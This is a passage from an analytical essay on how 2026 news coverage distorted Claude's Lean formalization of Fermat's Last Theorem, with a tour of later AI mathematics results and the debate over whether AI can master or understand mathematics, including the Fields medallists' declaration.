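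| 9 Sept. | Al Watan, Arabic | Claude يصوغ مبرهنة فيرما | Claude formulates Fermat's theorem | formulates | Describes putting the theorem into code |
| 10 Sept. | 张, Science and Technology Daily, Chinese | AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？ | AI completes formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in only 11 days: is mathematical proof entering the age of machine verification? | completes | Names Wiles |
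| 12 Sept. | Kowal, Chip, Polish | Claude zrobił to, czego nie potrafili najwięksi naukowcy. Błyskawicznie rozprawił się z wielkim twierdzeniem Fermata | Claude did what the greatest scientists could not. It dealt with Fermat's Last Theorem in a flash | did; dealt with | Calls the work a formalization of the proof |
| 13 Sept. | Udinmwen, TechRadar, English | Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude … | | formalizes | Mentions a 129-page proof |
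| Sept. | The Next Web, English | The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days | | did | Names Wiles |
| Sept. | Spektrum, German | Lean-Beweisprüfer: Fermats Großer Satz in elf Tagen durch KI verifiziert | Lean proof checker: Fermat's Last Theorem verified by AI in eleven days | verified | Describes a formalizing project |
| Sept. | Decrypt, English | (Claude solved Fermat's Last Theorem) | | solved | Says Wiles had already proved it |

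None of the 15 quoted headlines mentions Wiles, although at least six of the articles under them do. Naming him would have been the simplest way to show that the proof was not new.

The wording changed most clearly when someone compressed or retold the story. It did not get steadily worse. HuffPost Greece wrote of a "nightmare" two days after the announcement, while TechRadar was still using "formalizes" a week later.

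### The August precedent

Something similar had happened a month earlier, after Anthropic announced Claude's partial result on the zeros connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American published *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* to correct a public misunderstanding, and said at the start that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

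The article blamed part of the confusion on how similar the two problems sound. The Riemann hypothesis concerns every zero, and a single zero in the wrong place would refute it. Claude had raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis, but even raising that share to 100% would not prove it. The percentage is the value the share approaches as more and more zeros are counted, so it can be 100% while exceptions remain. Perfect squares, for example, make up 10% of the first 100 whole numbers and 1% of the first 10,000, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. In this sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

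Anthropic had not encouraged the mistake. In August it wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and James Maynard praised the announcement in Scientific American as "remarkably restrained". In both months, the story was exaggerated despite a fairly careful announcement. The August error was to say that an open problem had been solved, while the September error was to credit Claude with solving a problem that someone else had solved three decades earlier.

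Other news, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, made the Fermat story easier to misread. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also been using Anthropic's models to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. On 15 August they had proved that the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down, and they had confirmed the proof in Lean. In this case Lean checked new mathematics, but a casual reader who saw both this story and the Fermat one would have found AI, a famous problem and a proof in Lean in each.

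In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Scientific American had written about in August, so it was now accurate to call that problem "solved". Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) was as bold as anything written about Fermat, but this time the headline described a discovery.

Several other outlets were more cautious. Pinto's (2026) *IA Claude terá ajudado a resolver um dos maiores problemas da matemática*, on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, uses the verb form "terá ajudado", which means that Claude had reportedly helped to solve the problem. *Un empleado de Anthropic dice haber usado la IA*, on the Dominican site Acento, republished a BBC News Mundo headline in which an Anthropic employee says he used AI to solve it. In Russia, Герцен's *Ученый Anthropic заявил о доказательстве одной из главных нерешенных задач математики*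 likewise attributed the claim to a scientist at the company.

These writers hedged more about a real discovery than Decrypt had about a formalization. One likely reason is that editors know to be skeptical of a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they attribute the claim to somebody. Nobody disputes that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and an editor who is sure of the result may not ask who deserves credit for it.

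### Novels, records and two sentences

Numbers and descriptions also changed as the story spread. Decrypt compared the length of Claude's code to 160 novels. It may have divided the code's 13 million lines by 80,000, a common word count for a novel, which gives 162.5. If so, it counted each line of code as a single word.

A fairer comparison would use lines for both. At 40 lines a page, a 300-page novel has 12,000 lines, so 13 million lines would fill about 1,080 such books. This is still crude, because lines of code vary in length and some of these are boilerplate, but Decrypt's figure probably understates Claude's output by a factor of six or seven.

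张 gives the same figure in Science and Technology Daily, without a source. The match is better evidence of copying than a correct number would be, because any two reporters who read Anthropic's post would agree on 13 million lines, but they are much less likely to make the same odd conversion independently. It doesn't prove that 张 took the figure from Decrypt, since both could have found it somewhere else.

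The Chinese article also reported a number correctly but changed its meaning. 张 put Buzzard's increased confidence in the old proof under a subheading that translates roughly as "Correct judgment rate rises from 99.9% to 100%". This makes Buzzard's confidence in a single proof look like the measured accuracy of a system, as if earlier methods of checking proofs were wrong once in a thousand times.

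Anthropic called Claude's work the largest Lean proof ever constructed. SiliconANGLE turned this into the "largest-ever file of its kind", although the proof consists of tens of thousands of files. Other coverage left out Lean and called the work the longest math proof ever.

That last version is false. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if you color every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²) must be all one color. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. At 100 characters a line, Claude's 13 million lines would come to 1.3 gigabytes, so the older proof is more than 100,000 times larger. It is a gigantic search through cases, written in a format meant for machines, and it contains far less mathematical theory than Claude's proof does, so size is a poor measure of what either proof achieved.

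Claude's code was the largest Lean project only briefly. Axiom's Stacks Project library is about 3 million lines longer. Герцен reported that the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis came in nearly 175,000 files, about six times the number of proof files in the Fermat project.

The Next Web understated how much human help Claude had. Anthropic had written that people's mathematical input was limited to "occasional high-level instructions" from Tianyi Peng, followed by a colon and two short examples. The Next Web took the examples for the complete list and used the subheading "Human input was two sentences". This leaves out other input, such as the human reviewer's remark that led Claude to return to its Mazur section.

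SiliconANGLE stayed closer to the original wording with "a limited amount of high-level input". Al Watan wrote that Claude had worked semi-independently, a slightly weaker claim than Anthropic's "largely autonomously". The phrase "two sentences" also covers only what people typed while the agents were running, not the human work that went into the published exposition and Mathlib.

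## Whether AI can master all of mathematics: Schofield's remark and the autumn debate

Lynne Steuerle Schofield of Swarthmore College told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that neural networks cannot master all of mathematics.

A claim like that could be about logic, since some statements cannot be proved. It could be about today's AI systems, which may improve. It could also mean that a machine can prove theorems without understanding them, or without knowing which ones are worth proving. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is weak evidence on all of these points, and the mathematicians who argued about them in the autumn were mostly thinking of other results.

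### The limits that logic sets

In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted mathematics to be consistent, complete and decidable, as the computer scientist Moshe Vardi recounted in a talk that the US National Academies summarized. Axioms are consistent if they never lead to a contradiction, and complete if every statement has a proof or a disproof. They are decidable if some mechanical procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof.

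Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Hilbert could not have all of this. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough that a computer could list them, then there is a statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936.

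Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about arithmetic. He then built an arithmetical statement, called G, that is true exactly when the axioms don't prove it. If G had a proof, that proof would have a number, and a finite calculation would confirm that the number encodes a proof of G. That calculation would disprove G, so the axioms would contradict themselves. Therefore, if the axioms are consistent, G has no proof, which makes it true.

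The argument doesn't depend on who or what is looking for the proof, so a number theorist and an AI agent who both work from Lean's axioms face the same unprovable statements. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people have an advantage, because they can see that G is true while a machine confined to the axioms can't prove it. The usual reply is that people can see only that if the axioms are consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that too.

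People can also adopt new axioms. The best-known reason to want some is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. An AI system could add an axiom as easily as a person. Choosing a good axiom takes judgment, and incompleteness gives no reason to think that machines must have worse judgment than people.

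Hilbert's hope for a decision procedure failed in 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can always tell whether a statement has a proof. A program can still list every possible text in order of length and check whether each is a valid proof. This search will eventually find a proof if one exists, so even a very simple program could in principle find every theorem that people can prove from the same axioms. In practice the search would take far too long, because an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰ texts of just 100 characters. For a person or a machine, being good at mathematics largely means finding proofs without searching this way.

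Until Wiles found a proof, people could reasonably wonder whether the usual axioms could settle Fermat's Last Theorem at all. If they couldn't, the theorem would have to be true, because a counterexample would be four numbers that anyone could check by arithmetic. Claude started from a theorem that people already knew how to prove, so we can't infer anything from its success about statements that have no proof.

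Logicians also ask how strong the axioms must be to prove the theorem. Harvey Friedman conjectured that very weak axioms for arithmetic are enough to prove every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* that concerns only finite objects. Claude's proof doesn't show whether they are enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean's built-in rules are far stronger than Friedman's axioms, even without Lean's three standard axioms.

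### The limits of present systems

Claims about what AI can't yet do in mathematics went out of date quickly in 2026. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay that predates OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though it acknowledged that they were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers.

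Leslie Ann Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist, works at the intersection of combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), she wrote that she had not believed AI could solve major problems until she saw it do so at the end of July. By 23 September she thought a single prompt could solve some difficult problems, including a few she had tried and failed to solve. Her sample prompt asks the model to keep trying, build a Lean certificate and write up the result as a paper. One short sentence of the prompt requests the formalization, a task that took Claude's agents 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem.

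Forty-two fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society gave a similar timescale in an open letter in September. They estimated that leading models had gone in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research (quoted in Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Times Higher Education).

OpenAI announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. 中国新闻周刊's *数学在被毁灭？* (2026) reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had published key progress on related questions the day before, and that Buckmaster suspected drafts he had put into OpenAI's coding tool had reached the model. OpenAI denied this, but conceded that it couldn't entirely rule out an indirect influence through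 training data.

In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP, appeared the same month. The result means that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large square grid of numbers. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, which is much easier to compute, but with every minus sign changed to a plus.

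After the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, it is hard to maintain that AI can only rework mathematics people have already done, because both problems had defeated mathematicians for generations. If Buckmaster is right, the Navier–Stokes solution is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. The Riemann proof tests what a mathematician and an AI system can do together, since Alpöge took part in it.

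The Fermat run could not have provided this sort of evidence, because a proof of the theorem was already known, although Claude's agents often had to work out for themselves how to prove a lemma. The run did show that agents could keep tens of thousands of theorems consistent with one another, which is useful in research too. Someone who concluded on 5 September that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis would have been right, but the Fermat formalization was a poor reason to think so.

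If mastering all of mathematics means solving every problem, AI has not done so. Goldberg notes that the single-prompt method doesn't work for every problem. In October OpenAI presented a proof of only a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. People had not solved these problems either.

### Checking a proof and learning from it

A claim that AI can't master mathematics is harder to test if "master" means "understand". In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu reports a talk in which Terence Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, the stage at which a proof turns into mathematical understanding. Panidapu thinks AI is well suited to generating and verifying proofs because both have the clear objective of finding out whether a statement is true, but digestion has no such test.

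For Fermat's Last Theorem, verification in Lean came last, after number theorists had spent three decades digesting the proof.

Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) makes the distinction in philosophical terms. He wrote in April that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally asked what justifies a claim to knowledge, but that people ultimately want understanding from mathematics. Avigad supports formalization, and in October he joined Buzzard in calling for a careful effort to formalize all of mathematics. A Lean proof gives about the strongest justification anyone could want, but a reader may still finish it without knowing why the theorem is true.

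Goldberg explains why by comparing proofs to walking directions. If a friend tells you to go down one street and turn left at the next, you learn the route. A Lean proof is more like being told to pick up your left foot, move it six inches, then move the right one and avoid the pebble. You would arrive if you followed the instructions exactly, but you wouldn't learn the way.

Claude's 13 million lines fit that description well, but the agents followed a 1995 exposition that already gave the ordinary directions. Goldberg worries more about problems for which AI supplies only the footsteps, or only the address.

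Goldberg's main example is the Jacobian conjecture, which she dates to 1884 and which an AI system disproved in July. (It has little to do with the Jacobian of a curve, which appears in the Fermat proof.) The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each given by a polynomial. It says that if a certain determinant of the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, the map has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. The counterexample takes up a few lines, and anyone can check it, for example by multiplying out the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant and then finding two different inputs that give the same output, which rules out an inverse. Goldberg complains that none of this teaches her anything.

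This case is easy to check without Lean, so poor readability can't be the whole problem. A counterexample can be short, correct and clear, and still leave people wondering how anyone thought of it.

### The Fields medallists' letter

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a "tool and proxy" for gaining insight.

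The signatories argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could settle one without them. Other mathematicians then gave talks, discussed the work and simplified it until a textbook could present it to students. The signatories fear that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. Mathematicians would then get a stream of "true/false" statements in place of the ideas that used to come with solutions.

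The declaration mentions neither Fermat nor Lean. Tao wrote that it grew out of discussions during the previous week, which was also the week after Anthropic's Fermat announcement. But a more obvious trigger is AI's solution of one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, which Howlett linked to the declaration in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

Several signatories also have good reason to value formalization, including Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Tao, whose own theorems have been formalized. It would be a mistake to read the 25 signatures as opposition to Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

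The signatories' worry about lost ideas barely applies to the Fermat run. Mathematicians had already given talks on Wiles's proof and simplified it, as the signatories describe, and Claude did not take the discovery from anyone. Their objection to benchmarks applies more, because Anthropic presented the work largely as a demonstration of what its model could do for other proofs.

Stanislav Smirnov, another signatory, gave 中国新闻周刊 a version of the argument on 12 September. Two friends had told him that mathematicians who complain about AI are like laborers complaining about an excavator. He replied that the comparison should be set at an archaeological dig, where the excavator is faster but may destroy objects that slower workers would have preserved. He thought the ideas that come up while people explore a conjecture might matter more than a long proof of it.

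The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports Smirnov. Ernst Kummer didn't prove the whole theorem, but his work on it and on related problems helped found algebraic number theory. If a machine had delivered a proof in 1840, mathematicians might have had less reason to develop the subject. By 2026, they had already found the valuable ideas that the problem led to.

РИА Новости's *Ведущие математики мира написали открытое письмо об опасности ИИ* (2026) covered the declaration the day after it appeared. It includes the declaration's central point, that problem-solving is a means to understanding, and mentions Navier–Stokes as background. It omits the signatories' view that AI could also enhance and accelerate genuine study, so nothing in the report balances the headline about the "danger of AI".

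### Objections to the letter

Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who work on problems in order to understand. He counts himself among those whose temperament seems wrong by the declaration's standards.

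Gowers begins with Fermat's Last Theorem, which he tried to prove when he was about 11. He started by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are 6 and 6. He noticed that if you start from nth powers and keep taking gaps, you always reach a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n).

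The discovery did not lead to a proof, but he understood difference sequences much better when a teacher introduced them later. He and the signatories agree that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it, and he tells the story to support this point. Neither Claude's formalization nor Wiles's printed proof could have given him that experience.

Gowers also discloses that OpenAI gives him free early access to models but has never paid him. He adds that AI has undercut the work of his research group in Cambridge, which was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models have learned to prove interesting theorems without insights from that research. Gowers finds this demotivating, though he still thinks it is worth studying how people prove theorems.

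Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed with the declaration more sharply. Proofs and Prompts published his reply in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on 18 September, and by then the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have changed before, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and then to computer-assisted proofs. He also cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one person can fully absorb. If it takes a whole community of mathematicians to interpret an AI proof, he doesn't think that is necessarily a flaw.

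The classification is a good answer to the claim that a single person must understand a whole proof. It applies less well to the AI proofs that worry Goldberg, because a mathematician wrote each part of the classification and could answer questions about it. An AI proof may appear before any mathematician understands any of it. Nguyen is right that people can still interpret the proof afterwards, but they would have to want to.

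### Choosing the questions

Henry Cohn, who proved the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem with Viazovska and three colleagues, wrote a guest essay on Tao's blog titled *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He argues that people can't ask for answers and leave the understanding to others, because someone who lacks the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know. In his view, even a person who cares only about useful answers depends on people who understand the subject.

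Claude's agents did choose some questions when they wrote their intermediate statements, but they had a fixed goal, and a statement was good if it helped to reach it. When Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution to Fermat's equation would give a peculiar elliptic curve, he had no list of open statements from which to learn that elliptic curves were relevant. Formalizing his idea forty years later doesn't test whether a machine could have had it.

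Goldberg doubts that AI will ever supply key ideas of that kind. The evidence was already mixed by then, since James Maynard had said in August that Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis seemed to contain a real new idea. Maynard also signed the medallists' declaration, which is compatible with his remark because a machine can have a new idea that people fail to learn from.

Goldberg also argues that even if AI could supply the ideas, the world would still need people with the skills to understand them, because the purpose of research is to advance human understanding. She expects AI to dominate problem-solving for about 20 years, during which young mathematicians may have no suitable problems to learn on. She calls this the biggest crisis in mathematics since Gödel's theorem ended Hilbert's program.

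### Proofs that arrive faster than readers can follow

About 300 people crowded into the Royal Society in London on 29 October to discuss mathematics in the age of AI, and another 700 joined online. Luckhurst reports that the organizers, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford, wanted to find a constructive path forward, and that the mood was focused and not entirely gloomy. Some of the discussion covered ordinary mathematics, including recent work in number theory.

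By then AI proofs were accumulating faster than people could study them. Губайловский, in *Как машины научились доказывать теоремы и навсегда изменили математику*, credits *Nature* with observing that a proof can now be checked faster than it can be understood. He describes Lean as the arbiter that mathematicians trust, even for the Riemann hypothesis. Reading the more than 250,000 pages of that proof at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

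A result can be useful before anyone has done that reading. Мамров (2026), in *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ*, summarizes a Financial Times interview with the number theorist Dongryul Kim. When OpenAI proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture in October, Kim's own work became simpler because he no longer had to deal with several technical complications. He also said that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and that this put everybody in a very strange position.

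Mathematicians often rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Kim's situation is strange because he may have no colleague to ask, whereas anyone with a question about Wiles's proof can still find one.

*Крик души ученых* (2026) is a translation of a Financial Times article on this problem, published by the Russian site ИноСМИ. The site ran it under a headline saying that neural networks had solved the problems of the century and nobody understood how. In its own summary, the site is more cautious and writes only that things are "not always clear".
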